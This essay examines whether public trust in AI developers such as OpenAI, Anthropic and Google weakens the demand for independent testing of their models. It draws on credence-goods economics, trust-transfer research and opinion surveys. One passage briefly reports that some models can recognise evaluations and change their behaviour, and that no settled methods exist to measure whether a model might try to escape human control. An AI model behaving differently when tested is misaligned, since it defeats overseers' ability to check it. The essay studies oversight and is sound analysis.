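# When public trust in AI developers substitutes for verifying model behaviour

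## What it means for trust to replace checking

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A small number of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and release these models. Most people who use frontier models, vote on rules for them or write those rules have never tested one and would not know how. They judge a model by their opinion of its developer, which they base on the company's name, its other products and perhaps a public promise or two about safety. The question is whether this habit weakens the demand for outside testing, and whether less testing happens as a result.

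### Trust and verification

The usual definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the one who trusts, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Trust is therefore a willingness to take a risk, which is different from taking one. A hospital, for example, may use a model it distrusts because it has no alternative. The definition also places trust in situations where nobody is watching. If a developer behaves well only because an inspector would otherwise catch it, its customers can deal with it without trusting it, which Mayer and colleagues call cooperation.

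They also described trust replacing supervision in offices. When employees work in self-directed teams, managers can no longer observe them directly and have to rely on trust instead. The worry about AI developers is that trust comes first, and people who trust a company then stop wanting anyone to watch it.

A party is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on, and people can trust a party that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does. Mayer and colleagues argue that people judge trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity, and that the judgement holds only within a domain. A company's engineers may be superb at building models but only mediocre at finding their flaws. Mayer and colleagues define benevolence as wanting to do good to the other party apart from any profit motive, which is a lot to assume of a company.

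Their model describes one person's trust in another. Frank, Jacobsen and colleagues (2023), in *In companies we trust*, extend the definition to companies and separate trust in a company from trust in its technology. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can be trusted. Dorsch and Deroy describe the dispute in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*. One side holds that a machine has no goodwill and can at most be reliable, so trust belongs with the people who build and deploy it. The other side thinks people already live in a web of trusting relationships and may as well extend it to machines. The dispute doesn't need to be settled here, because someone who claims to trust a model at least expects it to behave well, and a test can confirm or contradict that expectation.

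Verification means establishing whether a claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for confirming a specific claim or commitment, and "evaluation" for the broader activity of measuring the characteristics of a model or company. An evaluation is independent when the people who run it neither work for the developer nor answer to it. The alternative is a self-report, the developer's own published account of its model's tests and risks.

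### Why users cannot look for themselves

Anyone can test a chatbot by typing questions into it, but only to a limited extent. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of every 100,000, about 99% of people who have had 1,000 conversations with it will never have encountered that behaviour.

To check a model properly, an outsider needs to know how the developer built it and what the developer's own tests found, and developers publish less of this than they used to. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of the drop may come from changes to the index, which rewrote many indicators and scored several companies for the first time, but some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, published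 the computing power used to build its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data and computing power were among the topics companies disclosed least about. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so an outsider can't tell whether a good score reflects ability or memorised answers.

More openness would only partly help. Some details are legitimately confidential, as Brundage and colleagues concede, and interpreting them takes an expert anyway. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, writes in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026) that even where the testing software is open to all, no outsider can confirm that the model tested is the one on sale. Some models can also now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety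 Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is much to verify yet, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that a tester could prove or disprove, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

Economists call goods like this credence goods, meaning that the buyer cannot cheaply judge their quality even after use. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the category. A shopper can inspect a shirt before paying for it and taste a wine afterwards, but a patient whose appendix is removed recovers without ever learning whether it was diseased. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) traces fraud in these markets to two conditions. The buyer lacks expertise,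 and the expert who diagnoses the need also sells the remedy, because one firm can do both jobs more cheaply than two. Similarly, the developer that tests a frontier model also sells it, partly because testing costs less for a firm that already has the model, the staff and the computers.

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two meanings of "credence good". In the first, a car owner can tell that the car runs again but doesn't know which repair it needed. In the second, a buyer of organic food knows what they want but can't tell whether they got it. Model safety is closer to the second. Users want a model that won't leak files or help a poisoner, but they can't tell from normal use whether they have one.

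Users can check some of what a model does for themselves. A programmer can find out within an afternoon whether it writes working code. That may make matters worse if the programmer then treats the working code as evidence about behaviour they haven't checked, such as how the model handles files or responds to a poisoner.

### Three claims and three groups

"Trust replaces checking" runs together three claims that need separate evidence:

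1. Trust in a maker raises trust in its products.
2. Trust in a maker lowers demand for checking those products.
3. Less checking then takes place.

Claim 1 is trust transfer, the carrying over of trust from a known party to something linked with it. Claims 2 and 3 together make up substitution. Each claim can hold without the next. Someone may trust a carmaker and its new car and still want crash tests. Demand for checks may fall while the amount of checking stays the same, because a law requires it or because rivals and journalists keep looking for faults. Checking may also shrink for reasons unconnected with trust, such as a developer refusing access or a testing body losing its budget. A drop in testing at a trusted company therefore proves little about substitution unless someone shows that the trust came first and contributed to the drop.

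Evidence on the three claims comes from experiments and surveys, recalls and regulatory failures in other industries, two withdrawals of AI models, and laws and testing arrangements from 2023 to 2026.

It also matters who trusts the developer. Users, including the banks and hospitals that buy a model for their staff, can test it, pay someone else to test it, wait, or go elsewhere. Voters can do none of this directly. Their trust matters only through what they ask of politicians, and asking takes almost no effort, so a voter who trusts a company may still back mandatory tests. Officials can order a test, hire testers, or accept the developer's self-report. Because there are few of them, a single regulator who takes a company at its word can remove a check that millions of people were counting on. A finding about one of these groups does not carry over to the others. If customers trust a developer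 but the regulator tests everything, claim 3 fails. If the public distrusts the developer and the regulator files the self-report unread, public trust did not cause the lack of checking.

### What a check is worth

Why would a sensible buyer ever skip a check? Because checks cost money, and a buyer who trusts the maker expects to find nothing. Let q be the chance, as the buyer sees it, that the product has a serious fault. Let d be the chance that the check finds the fault if it exists, L the loss the buyer avoids by finding it, and C the cost of the check. On average the check saves q × d × L, so it is worth buying when

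q × d × L > C.

In this example, which uses invented numbers to illustrate the logic, a serious fault would cost the buyer $1,000,000, and an outside test costs $20,000 and catches 80% of serious faults. The buyer should pay for the test if they put the chance of a serious fault, q, above 20,000 ÷ (0.8 × 1,000,000), or 2.5%. A buyer who trusts the developer and puts q at 1% expects the test to prevent $8,000 in losses, so they skip it. A wary buyer who puts q at 5% expects it to prevent $40,000 in losses, so they pay for it.

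Both buyers reasoned correctly. Trust affects the decision only through q, and whether the trusting buyer chose well depends on whether 1% was right. If the true figure was 5%, skipping the test cost that buyer $20,000 on average.

Doubting the test can lead a buyer to skip it, just as trusting the maker can. If models learn to recognise evaluations and d falls to 0.4, the threshold doubles to 5%, and the wary buyer no longer has a reason to pay. An observer who sees only that nobody ordered a test can't tell whether the customer trusts the company or thinks testing is useless.

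So far the buyer has borne the whole loss. With frontier models, much of the harm may fall on other people, so suppose the buyer bears only a quarter of it. When q is 5%, the test costs $20,000 and is worth $40,000 to everyone together, but only $10,000 to the buyer. The buyer therefore skips it, and would keep skipping it until q passed 10%. The difference between the test's value to the buyer and its value to everyone has nothing to do with trust, so a shortage of checking isn't by itself evidence of too much trust.

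One remedy is a credible outside audit, which Brundage and colleagues argue lets companies and agencies rely on a common assessment instead of each evaluating the model alone. Somebody still has to pay for the audit, and they accept that the cost rises with the level of assurance. They also worry that if only some developers submit to audits, the careful ones will bear the expense while less careful rivals make similar claims for less money.

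### When a good name is evidence

Relying on a maker's reputation is often reasonable. Most people, for example, take aspirin without testing it. This reliance is reasonable when other people have checked the maker's earlier products and would have publicized any problems.

A calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose a buyer initially puts the chance that a developer is careless at 20%, and assume, crudely, that careless developers always ship a serious fault and careful ones never do. Outsiders who would catch such a fault nine times in ten examine the developer's first model and find nothing. The chance that the developer is careless drops to 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4%. That is just under the 2.5% threshold, so the buyer can reasonably save the $20,000 on the next model. Now suppose nobody examined the first model. Its record would be spotless whether the developer was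 careless or careful, so the buyer's estimate should stay at 20%.

Buyers who rely on a developer's reputation instead of testing its models depend on other people to test them. A clean record may mean that testers found no problems or that nobody looked, and outsiders can't tell which. If every buyer trusts the second model because the first did well, nobody tests the second, and its clean record is no evidence about how the third will behave.

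The best argument for trusting a well-known company without a test is that it has more to lose, but its reputation restrains it only to the extent that it expects cheating to be discovered. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), which treats paid access to language models as a credence-goods market, raises particular concern about the many small providers with less reputation at stake. The paper also notes that tobacco companies, which were well known, manipulated scientific studies for decades.

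Dulleck and colleagues tested something close to this in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Sellers could see what each buyer needed and could supply less. Even without safeguards, sellers supplied the right quality about half the time, and 27% of them did so in all 16 rounds, so it was not simply foolish to trust them. The researchers then let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Where buyers had neither a choice of sellers nor a guarantee of sufficient quality, this brought sellers more trade but did not make them treat buyers any better. The researchers suggest that buyers may have become too credulous. However, buyers knew only their own history with a seller, so reputations were limited. Earlier experiments had found much stronger effects in markets where cheating was always discovered, as one would expect if reputation depends on detection to be effective.

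In one laboratory experiment, letting buyers confirm which quality they had received made almost no difference, while obliging sellers to supply sufficient quality made a large one. Buyers who could confirm what they had received still did not know what they had needed, so they could not tell whether the quality was sufficient. The obligation held because the experimenters built it into the game. Outside a laboratory, enforcing such an obligation still depends on checking, because a court or regulator has to establish that the product fell short.

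### Checking as a source of trust

Testing may also increase trust. Brundage and colleagues expect this because they think lasting adoption of AI needs trust, which has to come from credible scrutiny by independent experts. If they are right, the most trusted developers will be the most tested ones. A survey that finds high trust alongside heavy testing will then seem to refute the idea that trust replaces checking, even though it only reflects the effect of testing on trust.

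Checking a company's models can build trust in the company, and that trust can later lead to less checking. Testers examine the models for some years and find few problems, customers relax, and the next testing budget is easier to cut. Someone who looked only at the early or the late period would see just one of these effects. To establish which came first, one needs to know what people thought of the company before the amount of testing changed, which data from a single point in time can't show.

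## Whether trust in a company carries over to its AI products

A customer who trusts a developer has a reason to skip testing its model only if that trust extends to the model. Researchers studied how trust carries over long before chatbots, mostly with online shops and banks.

### Online shops and banks

Early web shoppers who followed a link from a site they trusted to an unfamiliar shop had little to go on except trust transferred from the first site. In *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*, Stewart (2003) reports an experiment in which a link from one website to another made people more likely to think that the two organisations did business together and resembled each other. People who thought so trusted the linked site more, and those who trusted it more were more willing to buy from it. A picture of a building on the site, which suggested a physical shop, also raised people's stated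 intention to buy.

Stewart and Zhang (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, used a similar set-up, in which people shopping for a laptop visited the websites of a well-trusted computing magazine and an unknown seller. In a pretest with 114 people, a link clearly made people think that the two organisations dealt with each other, but this had little effect on their intention to buy. The path from perceived dealings to trust in the seller had a coefficient of 0.21, and the path from trust to intention to buy had one of 0.29. Such coefficients are normally measured in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average, and multiplying them gives the combined effect. If someone's impression of a relationship was one standard deviation stronger, their intention to buy would therefore be stronger by about 0.06 of a standard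 deviation (0.21 × 0.29).

A developer's own model should inherit more trust than that. Stewart and Zhang expected trust to spread most easily between parties that people see as a single group, and a company and its flagship product are very closely linked.

Banks are a better comparison because the same company offers the new product. When branch banks were investing in websites, Lee, Kang and McKnight (2007), in *Transfer From Offline Trust to Key Online Perceptions*, noted that there was little evidence that trust in the branch would bring customers online. They tested this and, according to Frank and colleagues' summary, trust in the offline bank directly affected customers' intention to use its online service. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of trust transference in multi-banking channels; offline, online and mobile*, analysed 280 questionnaires and found that trust in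 the offline bank carried over to its online service, and that attitudes formed in both channels then affected how customers saw its mobile banking. In a survey of 202 people, *Offline and online banking* traced trust in a bank's online service to the quality of service at the branch.

The strength of the effect is less clear. The statistical model in *The Relationship between Offline Trust and Online Transaction in Internet Banking* explained 51.4% of the variation in customers' intention to keep using internet banking. But the model combined trust with the usual predictors of whether people accept a technology, so the share explained by trust alone is unknown.

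These customers also had decent grounds for trusting the website. Many had dealt with their bank for years, and the website did much the same job as the branch, with the same money. Someone who likes the way a chatbot polishes their emails has much weaker grounds for trusting another model from its developer to run commands on their computer.

### A survey of 23 companies

In March 2021, Frank and colleagues surveyed 503 Danish adults about 23 companies that sold groceries, mobile phone service, delivery, furniture, streaming or goods online. Each person answered for up to four companies they had recently used and imagined two new AI services from each. One would recommend things, such as ways to save money or items the customer might otherwise miss. The other would make decisions for the customer, such as renewing a subscription or ordering goods it predicted the customer would like.

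People rated how likely they were to start using each service, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). They also rated from 1 to 7 whether they would rely on the company, whether they would trust in it and whether it was trustworthy, and the researchers averaged these three ratings. The survey produced 1,845 pairings of a person with a company, each covering two services, for a total of 3,690 observations.

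Average trust in the companies was fairly high, at 5.05, but enthusiasm for their AI services was below the midpoint of 4. It averaged 3.78 for the service that made recommendations and 2.71 for the one that made decisions.

One person's answers tend to resemble each other, since somebody who dislikes AI will mark down every company's service. Frank and colleagues therefore used a mixed model, a form of regression that gives each person, company and industry its own starting level before it estimates what trust adds. Leaving out those individual starting levels, the result was

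intention = 3.23 + 0.39T − 0.54A − 0.14(T × A).

Here T is the person's trust in the company, measured in standard deviations from the average, where one standard deviation was 1.38 points on the 7-point scale. A is 1 for the service that decides and −1 for the service that recommends. The last term allows the relationship between trust and intention to differ between the two services. For the recommending service, each additional standard deviation of trust is associated with an increase in intention of 0.39 + 0.14 = 0.53 points. For the deciding service, the increase is 0.39 − 0.14 = 0.25 points, slightly less than half as much.

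| Trust in the company | Predicted intention, AI recommends | Predicted intention, AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 3.24 | 2.44 |
| Average | 3.77 | 2.69 |
| One standard deviation above average | 4.30 | 2.94 |

Even the highest trust in a company doesn't make up for the difference between the two services. Customers who rate their trust in the company 7 out of 7 have a predicted intention of about 3.0 for its deciding service, compared with 3.8 for the recommending service among customers with average trust.

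The link between trust and intention remained after the researchers controlled for age, gender, region and previous use of the company's AI, but it was modest. Trust in the company alone explained 3.9% of the variation in people's answers. Adding whether the AI recommended or decided raised this to 11%, so the AI's role mattered more than trust in the company. Differences between individuals explained far more of the variation than either. Once the model included trust, which of the 23 companies offered the service made no measurable difference.

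### Why trust counted for less when the AI decides

Frank and colleagues attribute the weaker link to poor fit. They argue that people accept a new product more easily when it suits their picture of the brand, and that an AI that makes decisions for the customer doesn't suit their picture of a grocer or a furniture shop, especially one they trust.

As a partial check, another 81 people in Denmark rated how consistent each service was with their image of the company they trusted most and the company they trusted least. For the most trusted company, the recommending service scored 5.04 out of 7 and the deciding service 3.38. For the least trusted company, the scores were 4.54 and 3.75. So people thought the deciding service fit the company they trusted most slightly less well than the one they trusted least, which is odd if trust in a company simply carries over to whatever it makes.

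This supports the claim about fit but doesn't establish that poor fit held back adoption. People may instead trust a company only for particular things, as Mayer and colleagues argued. A grocer that reliably delivers fresh food has not shown that it can judge what a customer wants, and it earns more when it orders more for the customer. Answers about the deciding service may also have been so near the bottom of the scale that any effect of trust was hard to detect, but the answers for the two services were spread about equally widely, which counts against this.

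The two explanations have different implications for AI developers. If brand fit is the reason, trust in a company whose whole business is AI should carry over fully to AI agents that act on their own, because no product would fit the brand better. If people want more than a good reputation before they hand over decisions, the link should stay weak for OpenAI or Anthropic too, and users would be most cautious with the products that can do the most damage. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and Frank and colleagues say they didn't capture the mechanism.

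They advise companies to consider launching highly autonomous services under a separate name, as Google's parent company did with its self-driving cars. Their advice to policymakers includes third-party certification to help consumers trust the companies behind such services. This treats outside checking as something to add when consumers no longer trust a service because of the company's name, which would make checking a complement to trust.

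### What the survey leaves open

Frank and colleagues did not vary people's trust, so they can't show that trust made people willing to adopt the AI services. People may trust a shop because they like its low prices or convenience, which may also attract them to its next service. Question order may also have affected the ratings, because people rated the company after saying whether they would use its AI services. Someone who had just said yes to a streaming company's AI may have rated the company more highly to be consistent.

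The trust coefficient also seems to combine two comparisons. One is between companies that the same person trusts to different degrees, which is close to what trust transfer means. The other is between people who differ in how trusting they are in general, and a generally trusting person may simply say yes to more things.

Respondents risked nothing by saying they were likely to use an imaginary service, and Frank and colleagues accept that actual behaviour may differ. They also surveyed only recent customers, so they missed people who had left a company because they distrusted it. The survey didn't ask about testing, so the answers can't show whether trust lowered the demand for it.

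The survey also predates ChatGPT. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China in early 2025 about two chatbots that people really use, the Chinese model DeepSeek and OpenAI's ChatGPT. All had recently used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product. People with more trust in institutions had stronger emotional trust in DeepSeek and rated its competence and reliability more favourably. DeepSeek's advantage was smaller among people with less trust in institutions.

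"Institutions" here means the systems that govern and regulate, so the trust that carried over to the model was trust in the state, not in its developer. Some of these users may trust DeepSeek because they believe a competent regulator is watching it. If so, they are relying on checks that may not exist. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the developer's name, because the two chatbots also differ in what they can do, how well they suit Chinese users and how easily people in China can access them. An experiment could isolate it by showing everyone answers from the same model under different developers' names.

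Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, did run an experiment about AI companies, though with unnamed ones. In February 2024, 600 people in Singapore graded imaginary companies, each of which the researchers described in five short statements. By varying the statements, the researchers could measure what each one added to the grade:

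- Full explanations of how the technology works, compared with none, added 1.82 points.
- Seeing the technology's benefits for society and acting on customers' feedback, compared with doing neither, added 1.52 points.
- Following international industry standards, compared with the company's own internal ones, added 0.62 points.
- Technology that copes with a variety of complex environments, compared with only standard ones, added 0.14 points.

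Explanations raised trust the most, although the statements gave participants no reason to think that they would understand the explanations or that anyone had confirmed them. Prissé and colleagues think that explaining the technology in public may be enough to give people confidence. If real developers gain trust the same way, a company's own fluent account of its technology could raise trust in the company more than submitting to outside standards would. The small effect of performance is less surprising given that even the weakest company in the experiment had technology that worked in ordinary conditions. Participants rated companies, not products, so the experiment provides evidence about where trust in a company comes from but not about how much of it carries over to its AI models.

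### Do people lean on trust when they know little?

Most people know little about how a frontier model behaves, so they may well rely on trust more heavily than they do with familiar things such as bicycles. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000) found this pattern in an influential study, *Perception of Hazards*, in which 91 people rated 25 hazardous technologies and activities. For each one, participants judged its risks and benefits, how much they knew about it and how far they trusted the authorities that managed it. Where people knew little, trust correlated strongly with lower perceived risk and greater perceived benefit. Where they knew a lot, there was no significant correlation. If the same holds for AI, a company's good reputation would most influence the people least able to check whether the company deserves it.

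A much larger replication did not reproduce the finding. In *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) asked 1,070 people in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States the same questions about the original 25 hazards and eight more. They committed to the main analysis in advance. Greater trust in the authorities again went with lower perceived risk, but the link was slightly stronger for hazards people felt they knew well (a coefficient of −0.18) than for those they felt they knew less about (−0.15). Knowledge made no significant difference to the link between trust and perceived benefits. Pauer and colleagues suggest that the original result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or that people have come to depend less on authorities now that they can look things up.

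The difference between −0.18 and −0.15 is too small to justify a new theory. The larger study does support a link between trust and lower perceived risk, whether or not people feel informed. Teaching the public more about AI might therefore do little to weaken that link.

In an exploratory analysis, Pauer and colleagues found that trust mattered slightly more when people felt they had less control over a hazard than they wanted (−0.13, against −0.10 when they felt they had more). Users of a frontier model have almost no control over how its developer trains it, so lack of control may describe their position better than lack of knowledge does. The effect is again small, though, and needs a test planned in advance.

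Neither study included AI among its hazards. A bigger problem is that both measured trust in the authorities responsible for a hazard, not in the companies that produce it. Someone who thinks that a capable regulator inspects nuclear power stations has a good reason to worry less about them, because checks take place. Someone who worries less because they admire the firm that built the reactor is not relying on checks, even if both people would put the chance of a serious fault at 1%.

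### Products without a label

*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) offers evidence on what people assume about an AI product when they know nothing about its maker and nobody has vouched for it. Pfeuffer showed 100 adults in Germany and Austria 16 invented products, eight smart fridges and eight voice assistants, each with the logo of an invented brand. Twelve carried a traffic-light label, on which red, yellow or green stood for how well the product met seven criteria for trustworthy AI put forward by the European Commission. The other four had no label. Pfeuffer paired labels, pictures and logos at random, so a product's appearance did not affect which label it got.

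People trusted products with better labels more, were more willing to accept and use them, and said they would pay more for them. Pfeuffer reports Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect. For trust, the factor was about 10 to the power of 231. That puts the existence of an effect beyond reasonable doubt, but it doesn't measure the effect's size, because a small effect can produce a huge factor if it is consistent enough.

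Products without a label got about the same ratings as products with a yellow one. Pfeuffer infers this from the ratings and reports no formal test of it. People mildly distrusted the unlabelled products, giving the fridges 2.54 out of 5 for trust and the voice assistants 2.41, but they didn't treat the missing label as a warning.

One objection is that the participants were guessing sensibly. They saw red, yellow and green equally often, so yellow was a fair estimate for a product whose label they couldn't see. But *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) reports the same result from an earlier experiment, in which 102 people rated products before seeing any privacy and data security labels. Those participants may have ticked the middle of the scale because they had nothing to go on, but that explanation works less well for the later experiment, which mixed labelled and unlabelled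 products.

If buyers in real markets behave this way, a maker that expects a red label should refuse to have its product rated, because buyers will then assume it is yellow. This wouldn't work with suspicious buyers, who would treat a missing label as a red one. Makers of middling products would then seek a rating, and soon only the worst products would lack one. Pfeuffer wants graded labels to be compulsory, and argues that they are better than a pass-or-fail certification mark. When certification is voluntary, a buyer who sees no mark can't tell whether the product failed or was never assessed. Such marks may not persuade buyers anyway. *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals* examined privacy seals, professional icons and advertised reputation as ways for online shops to win trust, and judged the seals ineffective.

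The participants gave unchecked products the benefit of the doubt without trusting the makers, since none of them had heard of the brands. Pfeuffer notes that people often wrongly presume that safeguards for AI already exist. So when the public seems unconcerned that nobody outside the company has tested a model, people may trust the developer, but they may equally have a vague belief that somebody must have checked.

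Pfeuffer also found that people who trusted AI more in general reacted more strongly to the labels, raising their ratings further for green and lowering them further for red. If trust replaced checking by making people indifferent to outside assessments, they should have reacted less. The analysis was exploratory, and Pfeuffer warns that part of the pattern could arise because less trusting people's ratings were already so low that a red label could hardly lower them. It also concerned trust in AI in general, not trust in the company selling the fridge.

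The makers' own advertising slogans, such as "Listens. Thinks things through.", had no effect, with or without a label. The companies in the Singapore experiment gained a lot from offering explanations, so a developer's own words may work better when they look like information.

The labels also didn't change how people rated the brands. When participants rated the 16 logos at the end of the experiment, the data fitted the assumption that labels had made no difference about 25 times better than the assumption that they had. If this held for real companies, a bad test result would hurt the product but not its maker's reputation, so the company would have less reason to fear one. But participants had seen each invented logo only once, beside one label, and may well have forgotten which label went with which logo. Pfeuffer points out that a single pairing is rarely enough to change how people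 feel about a brand. A company like Google already has a reputation formed over many years, and the experiment can't show whether a red light would damage that reputation or whether the company's name would lead people to discount the red light.

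## Whether people who trust AI companies want fewer limits on them

If trust in developers weakens the demand for checks, people who trust AI companies should ask politicians for fewer limits on those companies. The most detailed study of this concerns slowing AI development and banning some of it, which are blunter measures than testing.

### A survey of American adults in 2023

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers 1,099 US adults gave to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey between May and July 2023. The sample roughly matched the census on age, gender, ethnicity, education, income and region.

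The researchers measured trust in AI companies by averaging three answers, each scored from 1 to 7:

- how far people trusted the companies involved in AI systems
- whether they trusted the creators of large language models, such as OpenAI, to put safety over profits
- whether they trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions

Respondents could answer the questions about safety and control only with "no", "not sure" or "yes", scored as 1, 4 and 7. Average trust was 3.34, below the midpoint of 4.

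Each outcome was also an average of three answers on a scale from 1 to 7. Support for slowing AI development combined people's views on public campaigns and government regulation to slow it. Support for bans covered smarter-than-human AI, data centres large enough to train it, and attempts to make AI sentient. People leaned towards both, with averages of 4.79 for slowing and 4.71 for bans.

Bullock and colleagues report a standardised coefficient of −0.27 between trust in companies and support for slowing AI development. Among people who were alike on everything else in the statistical model, one standard deviation more trust (1.83 points) went with 0.27 standard deviations less support (about 0.42 points). People with the highest possible trust would be about 1.4 points less supportive than people with the lowest, on a scale from 1 to 7.

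| | Slowing, before adding risk | Slowing, after adding risk | Bans, before adding risk | Bans, after adding risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | 0.49 | – | 0.59 |

The link between trust in companies and support for bans depends on how trust in government is measured. The original measure included two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which isn't quite the same as trusting them. When the researchers used only the question about trust, the coefficient for trust in companies shrank to −0.07 and was no longer significant, even before they added perceived risk.

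The link between trust in companies and support for slowing AI is more robust, and the estimate of −0.27 may understate it. If trusting a company leads people to trust its products, some of the effect on support for limits will come through trust in AI technologies. The estimate leaves that part out because the model holds trust in AI technologies constant. The two kinds of trust were closely correlated, at 0.67.

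Among people with similar levels of trust in companies and in AI, those who trusted governments more were keener on slowing AI, as one would expect if people want rules only from a government that can enforce them. Without adjusting for trust in companies and AI, people who said they trusted governments were less keen on slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), because they tended to trust companies as well.

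### Does trust work through perceived risk?

Perceived risk was the average of the answers to four questions about whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm the respondent, people in the United States or future generations. Adding it to the model halved the coefficient for slowing AI and removed the one for bans. This result can be interpreted in two quite different ways.

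One explanation is that trust lowers perceived risk. Someone who believes that OpenAI puts safety first concludes that its models are unlikely to do harm, and so sees little reason to restrict them. The trusting buyer who skips a $20,000 test reasons the same way. Bullock and colleagues lean towards this explanation for people's views on bans.

The other possible explanation is that perceived risk drives both answers. Someone who reads that AI could wipe out humanity wants it stopped and also thinks poorly of the people building it. If so, a developer that won the public's trust through advertising would not weaken support for limits, because distrust did not cause that support.

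The numbers don't show which of these readings is right. Adding perceived risk to the regression changes the coefficient on trust by the product of two links, one between trust and perceived risk and the other between perceived risk and support for the policy. For slowing, the change was 0.13 and the link between risk and support was 0.49, which implies that people with one standard deviation more trust in companies rated the risk about 0.27 standard deviations lower (0.13 ÷ 0.49). The figures for bans give the same answer (0.16 ÷ 0.59). But the result would be the same whether trust lowers perceived risk or perceived risk lowers trust. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test causation.

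The measures of trust and perceived risk also overlap. A person who doubts that the creators of an AI can control its future versions is largely saying that AI is risky, yet that answer is used to measure trust in companies. Some of the link between them may therefore come from the wording of the questions.

The main limitation is that none of these questions is about independent evaluation. Someone who trusts OpenAI may oppose a ban on AI that is smarter than humans but still want outsiders to test every model, since models that pass can still be sold. People who trust no AI company may prefer the ban because they think tests would only make companies look responsible. The answers also come from a few months in 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and they concern AI companies in general. A person's opinion of a particular developer might matter more or less.

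### Distrust and regulation across countries

The idea that distrust of business creates a demand for regulation predates the debate about AI. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared up to 57 countries using the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. Where the share of people with no confidence at all in major companies was 10 percentage points higher, opening a business took about 16% more official steps, after adjusting for income, education and population.

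Within countries, too, people who distrusted major companies were more likely to think competition is harmful and to want the government to take more responsibility. In formerly communist countries, those who distrusted foreign companies were about 8 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy. But the correlation between distrust and regulation does not hold among poor countries, and Aghion and colleagues say their evidence is consistent with distrust causing regulation but does not prove it.

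They also wanted to explain something odd. Why do people who think their government is corrupt want more of it? In their model, some people are "uncivic", meaning that if they go into business they harm everyone else, for example by polluting or selling shoddy goods. Let u be the share of people who are uncivic and e the harm each uncivic business does, with e greater than 1. A business produces between 0 and 1, and 1/2 on average. If anyone may open one, society gets approximately

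1/2 − u × e.

If society regulates entry instead, officials decide who may open a business, and they are no more honest than anyone else. Honest officials turn everybody away. Uncivic officials demand a bribe of 1/2, which only uncivic applicants will pay, and only the more productive half of them can afford. A business therefore opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official, which has a chance of u × u, and then only half the time. Those businesses produce 3/4 on average, so society gets

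(u² ÷ 2) × (3/4 − e).

When e is 2, regulation becomes the better choice once more than about 27% of people are uncivic. If everyone is uncivic, society loses 1.5 without regulation and only about 0.6 with it. The officials are corrupt, but they keep out some of the worst businesses, so people can sensibly distrust them and still want them to regulate.

In the model, people demand regulation only because of the harm they expect businesses to do, which is a reason to take the first reading of the AIMS results seriously. The findings on trust in government also conflict less than they appear to. Aghion and colleagues found more regulation where people distrusted civil servants, but they did not hold distrust of companies constant, and the unadjusted correlation in the AIMS survey has the same sign as theirs.

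The model explains why people want bans much better than why they might want tests. Officials in the model cannot tell civic applicants from uncivic ones, so they can only shut people out. Independent evaluation is meant to give officials that missing information, and a government that could tell careful developers from careless ones would have less need to stop both.

In both of the model's stable outcomes, people also judge each other correctly. Either everyone is civic and nobody wants regulation, or everyone is uncivic and everybody wants it. The model therefore leaves out the main worry about AI companies, that people might trust a developer that doesn't deserve it. In the model, regulation also erodes trust, because officials who can demand bribes make dishonesty profitable. Brundage and colleagues expect independent scrutiny to build trust, and the bribery mechanism gives no reason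 to doubt this when auditors are honest.

### Surveys closer to testing

A much larger survey found no sign that trust in companies weakens support for regulation as such. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. People with high trust in technology firms scored 0.13 points higher than people with low trust, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers compared those who agreed with everyone else, people with high trust had about 30% higher odds of agreeing, whereas their odds should be lower if trust substitutes for regulation.

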